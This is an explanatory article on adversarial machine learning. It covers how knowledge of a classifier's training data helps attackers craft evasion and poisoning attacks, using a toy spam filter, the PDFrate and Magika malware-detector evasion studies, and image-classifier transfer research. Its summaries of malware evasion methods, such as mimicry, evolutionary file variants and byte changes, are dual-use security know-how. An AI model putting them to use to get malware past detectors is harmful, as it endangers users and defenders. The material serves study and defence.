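# How knowing a model's training data helps attackers fool it or poison it

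## What a classifier takes from its training data and what an attacker can know about it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories: an email into spam or legitimate mail, a file into malicious or harmless, a photograph into one of a thousand kinds of object. In machine learning, developers collect examples, label each with the right category, and run an algorithm that searches for a rule that agrees with the labels. The examples are the training data, and the finished rule is the model. Many of the model's mistakes come from its training data, so a person who knows the data can sometimes work out where those mistakes are. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attempts to exploit them. It is hard to tell from the field's literature how much an attacker gains from knowing the training data, partly because researchers use the term "black-box attack" for attacks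 by people who know very different things.

### Fitting a boundary to eight messages

Take an invented spam filter that measures two features of a message: the number of links in it, and its length in hundreds of words. Written as (links, length), the four legitimate messages in its training data are (1, 7), (2, 6), (3, 7) and (2, 8). The four spam messages are (6, 2), (7, 1), (8, 2) and (7, 3). The model gives each message a score,

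*s* = *a* × links + *b* × length + *c*,

and blocks the message when *s* is above zero. Training consists in choosing *a*, *b* and *c*. Logistic regression, a common method, measures the disagreement between scores and labels with a quantity called the loss, here the sum of log(1 + e^(−*ys*)) over the eight messages, where *y* is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. It then lowers the loss by many small corrections. If all three numbers start at zero, the first correction moves *a* in proportion to the links in the spam minus the links in the legitimate mail, 28 − 8 = 20, and moves *b* in proportion to 8 − 28 = −20. The number *c* stays at zero, since there are four messages of each kind. The data are symmetrical, so later corrections keep these proportions, and the finished rule is, up to scale, *s* = links − length.

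The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's output changes, in this case the line where the number of links equals the length in hundreds of words. With more than two classes, the boundary lies wherever two classes tie for the highest score, as defined in *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets* (2020). Real boundaries are much more irregular than a line. The same study found them even on the straight path between two dissimilar pictures of one class, where the path left the correct class and then re-entered it.

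The filter classifies all eight messages correctly, but so would the rule "more than 4.5 links" or the rule "shorter than 450 words". All three fit the training data equally well because spam in this collection happened to be short and legitimate mail happened to be long. Length is a dataset artefact, a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but has no bearing on the real task, and the algorithm gave it exactly as much weight as the links. The rules disagree on kinds of messages the owner didn't collect. The filter gives a long spam message at (7, 8) a score of −1 and lets it through, and it gives a friend's short note at (2, 1) a score of 1 and blocks it. The rule that counts only links handles both correctly. Long spam and short legitimate mail are the filter's blind spots, kinds of input on which it regularly fails because the training data covered them badly.

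A few long spam messages and short legitimate ones in the training data would have reduced the weight on length. An algorithm trained on very few examples may learn almost nothing that carries over to new inputs. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) trained ordinary image networks on at most 20 pictures from two classes. The networks soon fitted those pictures but could barely tell the classes apart on new ones. A classifier can also be very confident about inputs far from any training example. A message with 60 links and 200 words scores 58, which logistic regression turns into near certainty, although no training message has more than eight links. *Distance Learner* (2022) maps the same effect on an artificial spiral-shaped dataset, where a standard classifier assigned points very far from any example to a class with confidence close to 1.

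Two models with the same test accuracy can have different boundaries and disagree about particular inputs, a problem that *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) sets out to measure. But the training method narrows the range of likely boundaries. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites an earlier observation that independently trained networks often have similar decision regions. For *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), researchers retrained digit recognisers from five random starting points, and the size of the alteration needed to fool a model varied less between the five versions than between images. In the mail filter, anybody who runs logistic regression on the same eight messages gets the same line.

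### Attacking the input and attacking the training set

A spammer's message with seven links and 200 words is at (7, 2) and scores 5. Each extra hundred words lowers the score by one, so adding 600 words of harmless text moves the message to (7, 8) and gets it past the filter with all seven links. This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input after training but doesn't change the model. The padded message is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

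A poisoning attack changes the data from which the model learns. Suppose the spammer has to send a message at (7, 5), score 2, without changing it. Before the filter's next training run, the spammer mails out a harmless newsletter with seven links and 400 words, and the owner correctly labels it legitimate. The training data now contain spam at (7, 3) and legitimate mail at (7, 4). Any straight boundary that classifies all nine messages correctly has to pass between those two, so every longer message with seven links, including the one at (7, 5), falls on the legitimate side. A spammer who knew that (7, 3) was in the training data would know where to place the newsletter. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) points out that poisoning is also an option for an attacker who cannot change the input, such as one who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's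 harmless app.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its parameters, and can calculate the required 600 words directly from the formula. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the target but can send it queries or use a surrogate. Queries are inputs sent only to see the target's answer. For example, the spammer can open an account behind the filter and email it longer and longer versions of the message until one arrives. A surrogate is a model that stands in for the target. The attacker trains or obtains one and builds the adversarial example against it. If the example also fools the target, the attack transfers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses a strict version of the surrogate method, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while building the example.

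An attack can fail to transfer solely because of differences in the training data. Suppose the spammer trains a surrogate on another collection of mail, in which spam and honest messages have the same lengths. The surrogate learns to classify messages by their number of links, with a boundary between four and five. The spammer therefore cuts the links from seven to four, but the real filter gives the resulting message, (4, 2), a score of 2 and blocks it. Suciu and colleagues warn more generally that an attack may exploit gaps in the attacker's collection that the target's training data do not have. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, add that a complicated surrogate increases the risk of failure, because an example tuned to its irregularities can fail even against the same type of classifier trained on different data.

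### The four dimensions of FAIL

Most real attackers fall somewhere between white-box and black-box. Suciu and colleagues describe a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private training data, and some published and some undisclosed features. They also noticed that one well-known paper gave its "black-box" attacker the full feature representation, while another gave only the raw files. To remedy this, they propose the FAIL model, in which researchers specify the attacker along four dimensions, each with its own questions.

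| Dimension | What to ask about the attacker | In the mail filter |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which features are secret? Can the attacker obtain their exact values? | Does the spammer know that the filter counts links and words? |
| Algorithm | Does the attacker know the type of algorithm, the training procedure, the parameters? | Does the spammer know that the score is a weighted sum, and the weights? |
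| Instances | Does the attacker know all of the training examples, some, or none? Are those at hand enough to train a robust classifier? | How many of the eight messages does the spammer hold? |
| Leverage | Which features can the attacker change, and with what side effects? | Padding costs nothing; cutting links defeats the purpose of the message. |

Unlike the rest, leverage concerns what the attacker can do. Without enough of it, knowledge can be useless. A spammer who knows the whole formula but can add at most 400 words reaches (7, 6), scores 1, and stays blocked. Features the attacker cannot change, such as the reputation of the sending address, may also cancel the effect of those the attacker has changed.

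Demontis and colleagues use a similar scheme that covers only the attacker's knowledge. They write it as (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*), where *D* is the training data, *X* the features, *f* the learning algorithm and *w* the learned parameters. A hat marks each item for which the attacker has only a substitute. Their black-box attacker, (*D̂*, *X*, *f̂*, *ŵ*), knows the real features but has only substitutes for everything else, including the training data.

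### The survey of 164 attacks

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed the literature on black-box attacks against image classifiers from 2014 to 2023 and sorted the 164 attacks they found by what each assumes the attacker has. Two of their axes concern access to the target. One is whether the attacker can send queries before the real attempt, and the other is whether the target returns only a label, scores for the few most likely classes, or scores for all of them.

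The other two axes describe the data the attacker starts with. Quality is how much the attacker's inputs and labels overlap with the target's, which can be not at all, partly or completely. Quantity has two levels, depending on whether the attacker has enough data to train a model useful for the attack. Downloadable models complicate this scheme, because an attacker with no examples can still use a public model that someone else trained on the target's data. Suya and colleagues classify such an attacker as having zero data, and rate the quality by the data used to train the downloaded model.

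In this scheme, much of the work on attacks without queries falls under complete overlap. None of the 164 attacks assumes plenty of data with partial or no overlap, although Suya and colleagues judge this to be perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because an attacker can usually gather a lot of roughly similar material from the internet but can seldom sample from a company's private collection. The scheme also makes it hard to tell what the training data themselves are worth to an attacker, because "complete overlap" covers both attackers who hold the target's actual examples and those who hold fresh examples from the same distribution.

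### Four meanings of "knowing the training data"

In the most literal sense, knowing the training data means having the exact examples. A spammer with the eight messages can rebuild the filter's line and can also see that they contain no long spam. Outsiders have been in this position with PDFrate, a deployed detector of malicious PDF files, because its training files were public.

An attacker who has only similar examples is in a weaker position than one who has the originals, and how much weaker depends on what the two sets have in common. Eight other messages from the same mailboxes would probably give nearly the same line, whereas the spammer's collection with equal lengths gave a useless one. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that an attacker with as many samples as the target was built on can build a similar model, so keeping the originals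 secret gives little protection. That holds only if the samples share the originals' accidental patterns. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and its *Datasets* entry covers both the data an organisation used and data merely representative of it.

An attacker may instead know which public sources the developers used. If the filter's owner took half of the training messages from a public archive, the spammer can download the archive but does not know which messages the owner kept, how the owner labelled them, or what private mail the owner added. MITRE's *Acquire Public AI Artifacts* describes attackers searching repositories and cloud storage for such material. For poisoning, knowing the sources can be more useful than having a copy of the data, because the attacker then knows where to plant malicious examples.

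Finally, an attacker may know only the dataset's statistics. In the example, the average spam message is (7, 2) and the average legitimate one is (2, 7). The perpendicular bisector of the segment joining these points is again the line links = length, so an attacker can recover the whole boundary from the two averages without seeing any messages. Real data are less tidy, so class averages usually reveal less. The average over all eight messages, (4.5, 4.5), would have revealed very little.

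Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how much statistics about the training data help an attacker in a realistic case. They built universal perturbations, which are single faint patterns meant to change how a network classifies most of the images they are added to. Against VGG-16, an image network trained on the large public collection ImageNet, a pattern made without any knowledge of the data changed 45% of the classifications. Knowing the mean of the training data and the range of pixel values (0 to 255, which is no secret for any image model) raised this to 63%, and using actual training images raised it to 78%. Random noise of the same strength changed 9%. For the older network CaffeNet, the three figures were 85%, 87% and 92%, so the knowledge hardly mattered. The attackers had the target's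 parameters throughout, so these figures show how much data helps someone who already has the model.

### Why "black-box" often includes the training set

Under the official definition, most of this knowledge should disqualify an attack from being called black-box. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a black-box attacker may be able to query the model but has no other information about how its developers trained it. An attacker with data distributed identically to the training data is gray-box, an intermediate class for which NIST refers to FAIL. Demontis and colleagues and Li, Guo and Chen (2020) also assume that a black-box attacker doesn't have the training data.

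Three years later the same first author adopted the opposite convention. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) benchmarked more than 30 attacks on the assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the target "except for the training data". They report that in nearly all recent work the attacker either can train on the target's data or has a surrogate trained on the same dataset. Most researchers download their surrogates, and the popular public image models were all trained on ImageNet. A researcher who picks one of these as the surrogate and another as the target hides the target's architecture and parameters but shares its training set, perhaps without thinking about it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest held in 2017, lists training on the target's own dataset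 among a black-box attacker's options. *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* (2021) notes that sharing the training set also reveals the input size and the list of classes.

Researchers have for years criticised the practice of giving an attacker the target's training data but no knowledge of the model. Mopuri and colleagues called such attacks "semi white-box". Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, asked in what realistic situation an attacker would know nothing about a model yet have its exact training set. They note that companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely share their labelled data, so an attacker should be more likely to know the model type than the training data. In a stricter test, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*,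 attacked the commercial image service Clarifai without knowing its model, training data or set of labels. But Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, found that only two of 18 published attack techniques had been tested with a surrogate and target that did not share training data.

Jalwana and colleagues also tried to measure how much this overstates the attacks' success. They trained surrogates on about 1,000 freshly collected web images per class and used them to attack ImageNet models. The three groups of surrogates that covered the most classes lowered the models' accuracy by 54 to 58 percentage points. Surrogates that were themselves ImageNet models of similar architectures lowered it by 58 to 72 points. The comparison is confounded because the home-made surrogates covered only about two dozen classes, while the ImageNet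 surrogates covered all 1,000, and attacks in the same experiments generally transferred better when the surrogates covered more classes. Some of the difference must therefore come from the labels rather than the images.

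## A malware detector whose training files were public

PDFrate was an online service that scored PDF files for signs of malware. Its developers, Smutz and Stavrou of George Mason University, published the design in 2012. They had trained one of the service's three models on 10,000 files from Contagio, a downloadable archive that malware researchers contributed to, and the PDFrate website listed a digital fingerprint of each file. Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), matched the fingerprints to the archive and found all but one of the training files. They then attacked the live service with and without the training data, so their results show how much the data helped an attacker.

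PDFs were an obvious test case. They were the most dangerous kind of document for spreading malware from 2010 to 2014, according to Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto's 2019 survey, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, and it is easy to add material to a PDF without breaking it.

### How PDFrate scored a file

PDFrate searched the raw bytes of a file for text patterns and computed 202 features from them, such as the file's size, the length of the author's name, and the number of pages, fonts and JavaScript markers. It then classified the file with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of tests to the features (such as whether the file contains any fonts) and end in a verdict. PDFrate had 1,000 trees. They differed because each was trained on its own random sample of the training files, and the algorithm chose the test at each branch from only 43 randomly picked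 features. PDFrate's score was the percentage of trees that classified the file as malicious. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that on Contagio files the forest was 99% accurate and flagged only 0.2% of harmless files.

The developers had publicly described 135 of PDFrate's 202 features. Šrndić and Laskov wrote a program that computed those 135 and could change 68 of them. It could set 35 freely, mostly details such as the author's name and the creation date, but could only increase the other 33, such as the number of fonts. The program added material to a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate scanned, which changed the features without changing how the document behaved. A separate analysis service, Wepawet, confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

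The features depend on each other, which limited the attackers' control over them. Adding fonts, for example, makes a file larger, which shifts the relative position of everything in it. In one case the attack algorithm's target was a file with no JavaScript markers and a size of minus 426,760 bytes. The resulting file grew from 2,726 to 26,782 bytes and kept its three JavaScript markers, though it did gain dozens of fonts and pages. In general, the modified files were close enough to their targets to lower PDFrate's score.

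### Four attackers and two attacks

Šrndić and Laskov name their four scenarios, F, FT, FC and FTC, after what the attacker knows. F stands for the features, T for the training data and C for the classifier, meaning the algorithm and its settings. All four attackers know the features to the extent just described. The attackers in FT and FTC also have PDFrate's training data. Those in F and FC use a substitute collection of the same size, with harmless PDFs from web searches and malicious ones uploaded to the scanning service VirusTotal in March 2012. Šrndić and Laskov removed from this collection the four files that were also in the training data.

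Each attacker trains a local model, which in FC and FTC is a random forest with PDFrate's own settings. In F and FT, the attacker doesn't know the algorithm and trains a support vector machine (SVM), which fits the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

In the first attack, mimicry, the attacker picks a harmless PDF and adjusts the malicious file's changeable features to match it as closely as possible. The attacker repeats this with 30 harmless files in total, scores the results on the local model, and sends PDFrate only the one with the lowest score.

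The second attack uses gradient descent, a method that Šrndić and Laskov took from an earlier paper they had co-written, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. The attacker calculates which small change to the features would lower the local model's score fastest, makes it, and repeats. On its own this can lead to places where there are no training examples and the score means little, like the mail filter's near certainty about a message with 60 links. The attack therefore minimises

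*g*(*x*) − (*λ*/*n*) Σ *k*((*x* − *x*ᵢ)/*h*),

where *g*(*x*) is the local model's score for the file *x*, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the harmless files the attacker holds. The function *k* is large when *x* is close to one of them and fades with distance, at a rate set by *h*. The sum is thus an estimate of how densely harmless files populate the area around *x*. A larger *λ* pulls the result harder towards real harmless files, usually at the price of more changes. The method needs a score that changes smoothly. A random forest's score jumps whenever a tree changes its vote, so Šrndić and Laskov could use gradient descent only in F and FT, where the local model was an SVM.

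### What the training data added

For every attack, Šrndić and Laskov started from the same 100 malicious files. They drew them from PDFrate's own training data, which made evasion harder because the forest had already learned that these files were malicious. Before the attacks, 97 of the 100 scored 100%. The attackers made all their choices offline and submitted only the finished files, which received these median scores:

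| Scenario | Training data of the local model | Local model | Mimicry | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Substitute collection | SVM | 42% | 34% |
| FC | Substitute collection | Random forest | 37% | – |
| FT | PDFrate's own | SVM | between 29% and 42% | 29% |
| FTC | PDFrate's own | Random forest | 28% | – |

The attackers in FC and FTC differ only in their data, and using PDFrate's own training data lowered the median from 37% to 28%. With gradient descent, using that data lowered the median by five points (F to FT). Both reductions are small compared with what the attackers achieved without the training data, when the median fell from 100% to 37% and 34%. Knowing the algorithm lowered the median by about five points for a mimicry attacker (F to FC). Šrndić and Laskov conclude that the training data and the algorithm are "helpful but not crucial", and that knowledge of the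 features matters most. They didn't measure the effect of knowing the features directly, since all their attackers knew them.

Whether nine points matter depends on the threshold the operator sets. If PDFrate had blocked every file scoring above 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed in every attack except mimicry in F. With a threshold of 30%, the median file would have passed in FTC but been blocked in FC.

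The experiment may overstate the value of the training data, because the substitute collection was a poor match. An SVM trained on the substitute files classified only 61% of the Contagio files correctly, whereas one trained on Contagio classified 98.5% of the substitute files correctly. The SVM in F misclassified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before any alteration. An attacker with a better collection would presumably have lost less by not having the real training data.

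However, the comparison between F and FT may understate how much the training data help a gradient-descent attacker. Before training the SVMs, Šrndić and Laskov rescaled every feature using its mean and spread in the Contagio data, so the attacker in F was already using some statistics of the training data. In the mimicry attack, an attacker with the training data uses them both as a source of harmless files to imitate and to train the model that chooses among the 30 candidates, and the experiment doesn't separate the two benefits.

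### Predicting the score before sending the file

The training data made a larger difference to how well the attacker could predict the result. In FC, the mimicry files had a median score of about 18% on the attacker's local forest but 37% on PDFrate. In FTC, the local median was 29% and the real one was 28%. Šrndić and Laskov were surprised that these were so close, since their copy lacked 67 of the features and random forest training involves a lot of chance.

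Part of the error in FC probably comes from how the attacker chooses files. Picking the candidate with the lowest of 30 local scores favours files that the local model scores too low, and the less accurate the model is, the more misleading that lowest score becomes. A forest trained on PDFrate's own data makes fewer of these mistakes.

For an attacker who gets only one attempt, a reliable forecast can matter more than a slightly lower score. Suppose again that the operator blocks everything above 30%. The attacker in FC forecasts a typical score of 18%, sends the file and is caught. The attacker in FTC can see that a typical file will only just pass, and can hold back the doubtful ones. This works only if the forecast is right for individual files, which a match between two medians doesn't prove. The advantage was also smaller against PDFrate than it would be against a detector that hides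 its scores, because PDFrate showed its exact score to anyone who submitted a file.

### Retraining on the expected attack

Smutz and Stavrou had anticipated an attacker who knows the average and spread of the six most important features among the harmless training files, and sets those features in malicious files to random values from the same ranges. As a defence, they altered some of the malicious training examples in the same way, kept them labelled "malicious", and retrained the forest.

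Šrndić and Laskov reproduced this defence, which they call vaccination, with the ten most important features. It worked against the attack it was designed for but gave no protection against their own mimicry attack in the FTC scenario, where the retrained forest detected fewer than 10% of the files. The altered examples had taught the forest to recognise one kind of change, and mimicry changed the files' features in a different way. When they retrained the forest on mimicry files instead, it resisted mimicry.

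The expected attack was also a poor one to defend against, because it hardly works on real files. Smutz and Stavrou had tested it only by changing numbers in a table of features. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to build real PDFs with those values, they could change only five of the ten features, and the attack did little damage. An operator who used the defence would have remained open to an attack that does work on real files.

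### Evading PDFrate by trial and error

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) describes an attacker who doesn't need the training data or the exact features, but can submit files to the detector and see the score of each. The attack is a form of artificial evolution in which a program makes 48 variants of a malicious PDF by randomly deleting parts or inserting parts of harmless PDFs. It opens each variant in an isolated virtual machine to check that the malware still tries to contact the same internet addresses, and discards those that no longer work. The most promising variants go into the next round, for up to 20 rounds. The program also reuses sequences of changes that succeeded with one file to speed up its search on the next.

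For each of the 500 malicious files in the test, the program found a working variant that scored below 50%. This took less than six days on one desktop computer, or about 16 minutes per file. Xu and colleagues had selected the 500 from 10,980 Contagio files, mainly because most of the others showed no network activity in the virtual machine.

Xu and colleagues attacked Mimicus, the copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov had built from the 135 known features and the public training data, because they considered sending thousands of files to the live service an abuse of it. In principle the attack needed no training data, but the researchers could run it in private only because the training data were available. A criminal could have used the same copy to make unlimited queries without the operator noticing. The accurate forecasts in the FTC scenario suggest that many of the resulting files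 would also have fooled the real PDFrate, although Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

Their analysis also shows how the training data caused the forest's mistakes. One file's score fell from 99.8% to 43% after the program inserted pages from a harmless document. Of the features this changed, the number of fonts had by far the greatest effect. Most of the malicious training files contained no fonts, because malware writers had no reason to include text, while almost every ordinary document has some. This artefact of the dataset left the forest with a blind spot for malware that contained fonts. Inserting a single page disguised 155 of the 500 files. Someone with the training data could have found this weakness without querying the detector, by counting fonts in the two classes. The font count was the most important feature in Šrndić and Laskov's local forest.

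Xu and colleagues also attacked Hidost, a detector that checks which structural elements a PDF contains. Its developers had trained it on other files. For 388 of the 500 files (77.6%), variants made to fool Hidost also fooled the copy of PDFrate. An attacker could thus have evaded PDFrate most of the time without access to its data or scores. Variants made to fool PDFrate also fooled Hidost for only two files. According to Xu and colleagues, this is because changes to a file's structure also alter the counts that PDFrate uses, whereas the changes that fool PDFrate have little effect on Hidost's features.

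### Malware detectors in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* that research on PDF malware still builds mainly on the features of PDFrate and Hidost, and that detectors using those features remain easy to evade or raise too many false alarms. One detector hardened by repeated retraining on attacks flagged 4.96% of harmless files in the Contagio data. Liu and colleagues propose a detector that treats a PDF as a network of linked objects and uses a language model to represent what each object does. It caught every file in a test where they hid malicious code inside harmless PDFs, and it flagged 0.07% of harmless Contagio files. But its false alarm rate rose to almost 5% on a broader collection, and a version whose language model was trained on 20,000 files instead of 65,000 caught only 42% of the disguised malware.

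Commercial products also miss malware at first. For the dataset *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 6,315 malicious files, 805 of them PDFs, that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected when someone first submitted them. A standard classifier trained on other PDFs scored a random malicious PDF higher than a random harmless one 99% of the time in an ordinary test, but only 91% of the time when the malicious PDFs came from these 805. Nobody knows what the malware writers knew about the detectors, so the dataset is evidence that malware evades detection, but it doesn't show whether knowing the training data helped.

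*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured how much keeping a model's parameters secret hinders an attacker. The study tested Magika, a model that identifies file types, which Gmail used to help decide which malware scanner should examine an attachment. Google had published the same model as open source. Using the published parameters, the researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes, while keeping the files usable. With Gmail's permission, they also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners missed, removed its file extension, and got it through to their own Gmail account.

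A further test covered attackers who had to train a surrogate model on similar data. With ten changed bytes, an attack built on one surrogate succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for an attack that used the real parameters. Attacks built on several surrogates at once nearly matched that 90%. Since the surrogates had the same architecture as the detector and very similar training data, the drop to 35% mostly reflects chance differences between training runs. Google has since deployed a hardened version, and a well-equipped attacker needs to change 50 bytes to fool it 20% of the time.

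The closest recent counterpart to the PDFrate experiment used Android apps. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) randomly split each year's apps in half, then trained the target on one half and the surrogate on the other. The attacker sees only the target's verdict, "malicious" or "harmless", and can query it at most 20 times per app. A program practises on the surrogate to learn which pieces of harmless code to add to a malicious app and when to try the result on the target.

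When the surrogate and target used the same algorithm, the same features and apps from the same year, 96.6% of the malicious apps evaded detection, after an average of 3.6 queries. Having the target's exact training data could have added at most 3.4 percentage points. Across all 1,764 pairings of seven detectors, three sets of features and two training years, the attack succeeded 78.8% of the time. A program that chose its changes at random succeeded with 62.6% of apps in the matched pairings, which means that much of the weakness did not depend on what the attacker knew. All the targets were research models, and the test included only malware that every detector had caught before the changes.

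These results agree with the small gains in the PDFrate study. An attacker with plenty of data from the same source, or a few queries, can cause most of the damage without the original training data. *FRAME* (2025), a method for ranking threats to AI systems, also gives attacks on an email malware classifier a slightly higher risk score when they use similar public data (6.87) than when they use the real training data (6.48). Attacks using the real data score lower because the data are harder to get, even though they allow a more accurate surrogate.

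Retraining on attacks has improved since Smutz and Stavrou's attempt. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) reports that up to 90% of attacks still evaded detectors after basic retraining. When attacker and detector took turns adapting to each other, the rate fell to between 0 and 1.89%, in tests with one attack program and three families of malware. McFadden and colleagues retrained their detectors in 15 rounds, each time against a newly trained attacker, and cut the success rates of two white-box attacks to below 17%. Detectors they had retrained on the older of those attacks were over five times as vulnerable to the newer one. The protection also weakened as they gave the attacker pieces of code the defender had not used in retraining.

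## Why image classifiers trained on similar data make the same mistakes

An attack built on a surrogate can succeed only if the surrogate and the target make some of the same mistakes. In the malware experiments they often did, even when the attacker had trained the surrogate on different files. Researchers have studied the reasons most closely in image classifiers. Much of the explanation is that two models trained on similar pictures learn to rely on the same patterns, including patterns too faint for people to notice.

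### Two halves of a digit dataset

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found, for every picture they tried, a nearly identical one that a neural network misclassified. They named these altered pictures adversarial examples. One possible explanation was overfitting, meaning that the network had adapted to accidents of its particular training images. If so, a network trained on other images should classify the altered pictures correctly.

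To test this, the researchers split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in half. They trained three small networks, A and B on the first half and C on the second. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B's hidden layers had 123 and 456 units. All three misclassified about 2% of the test digits. For each network, they then searched for the smallest change to each test digit that would make that network misclassify it. These changes typically altered pixels by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

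An example altered as little as possible lies just across the surrogate's decision boundary, so a target whose boundary is slightly further away still classifies it correctly. Szegedy and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the alterations enlarged to 0.1. The table gives the share of altered digits that the target misclassified.

| Surrogate | Target | Target's training data | Smallest alterations | Enlarged alterations |
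|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | Same half | 6.3% | 96% |
| A | C | Other half | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | Other half | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | Other half | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | Other half | 8.2% | 50% |

With the enlarged alterations, training data made a large difference to how often images altered to fool one network also fooled another. Images altered to fool network A also fooled network B, which had a different design but the same training data, 98% of the time. They fooled network C, which had the same design but different training data, 43% of the time. This pattern nearly disappeared with the smallest alterations, and each figure comes from a single pair of networks, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

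With random noise as strong as the enlarged alterations, error rates stayed below 3%. An attacker with none of the target's training images still caused 8 to 18 times as many errors as noise did, so overfitting to particular images cannot fully explain the shared mistakes. But the two halves came from the same collection, so the attacker's images were about as similar to the target's as different images can be.

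### Features that people do not notice

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed both the errors and their transfer to neural networks behaving much like weighted sums. In a weighted sum over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, with every weight +1 or −1, random changes of 0.06 per pixel mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 1.7 (0.06 × √784). If every change has the same sign as its weight, the sum moves by about 47 (0.06 × 784). The same faint alteration moves the output of any other model with similar weights. This arithmetic doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar weights.

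Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the answer in the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, rescaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0.

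It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change *δ* to every input:

average of the lowest possible *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong class. Suppose that in a set of cat and dog pictures, one patch is 0.5 brighter than average in every cat picture and 0.5 darker in every dog picture, while the strength of a faint texture is 0.01 above average for cats and 0.01 below for dogs. After rescaling, both features equal +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, so either one predicts the label perfectly. If an attacker shifts each feature of a cat picture down by 0.05 before rescaling, the patch's rescaled value falls from 1 to 0.9 and still indicates a cat. The texture's value falls from 1 to −4 and now indicates a dog.

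Ordinary training selects features only by how well they predict the label, so a network will use the texture as readily as the patch. The texture occurs throughout the collection, so a second network trained on different pictures from the same collection will probably learn it too. Altering an image to reverse the texture will then fool both networks. If this explanation is right, an attacker needs data similar to the target's training data, but not the same examples.

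A non-robust feature may be a real difference between classes or an artefact of the dataset, like message length in the spam filter. For example, a faint texture may distinguish cats from dogs in pictures from any source, or it may come from the cameras or image processing used for one collection. Testing the classifier on more pictures from that collection cannot show which explanation is correct.

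### Training on mislabelled images

To show that real datasets contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels looked wrong. For each training picture, they chose a new class, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that people would still recognise as a dog might become a training example of "cat". They then trained a new network on these examples alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

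They did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and with a restricted version of ImageNet. They chose each new class at random in one variant and by a fixed rule in the other, under which, for instance, every dog would become a cat.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
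| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Nothing visible in the pictures matched the labels, so the networks can only have learned to recognise dogs from the faint alterations. The variant with random classes is slightly less convincing, because Gabriel Goh found that the alterations also carry a little information about robust features, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. The fixed rule excludes this explanation because it always paired the visible shape of a dog with the label "cat", so a network that relied on visible shapes would have called the test dogs cats. The network trained under this rule still classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

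In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features instead. They took a network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and rebuilt every training picture to contain mainly the features this network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the pictures, the resulting classifier had good accuracy but almost no resistance. The same training method could therefore produce a vulnerable or a resistant model, depending on the data.

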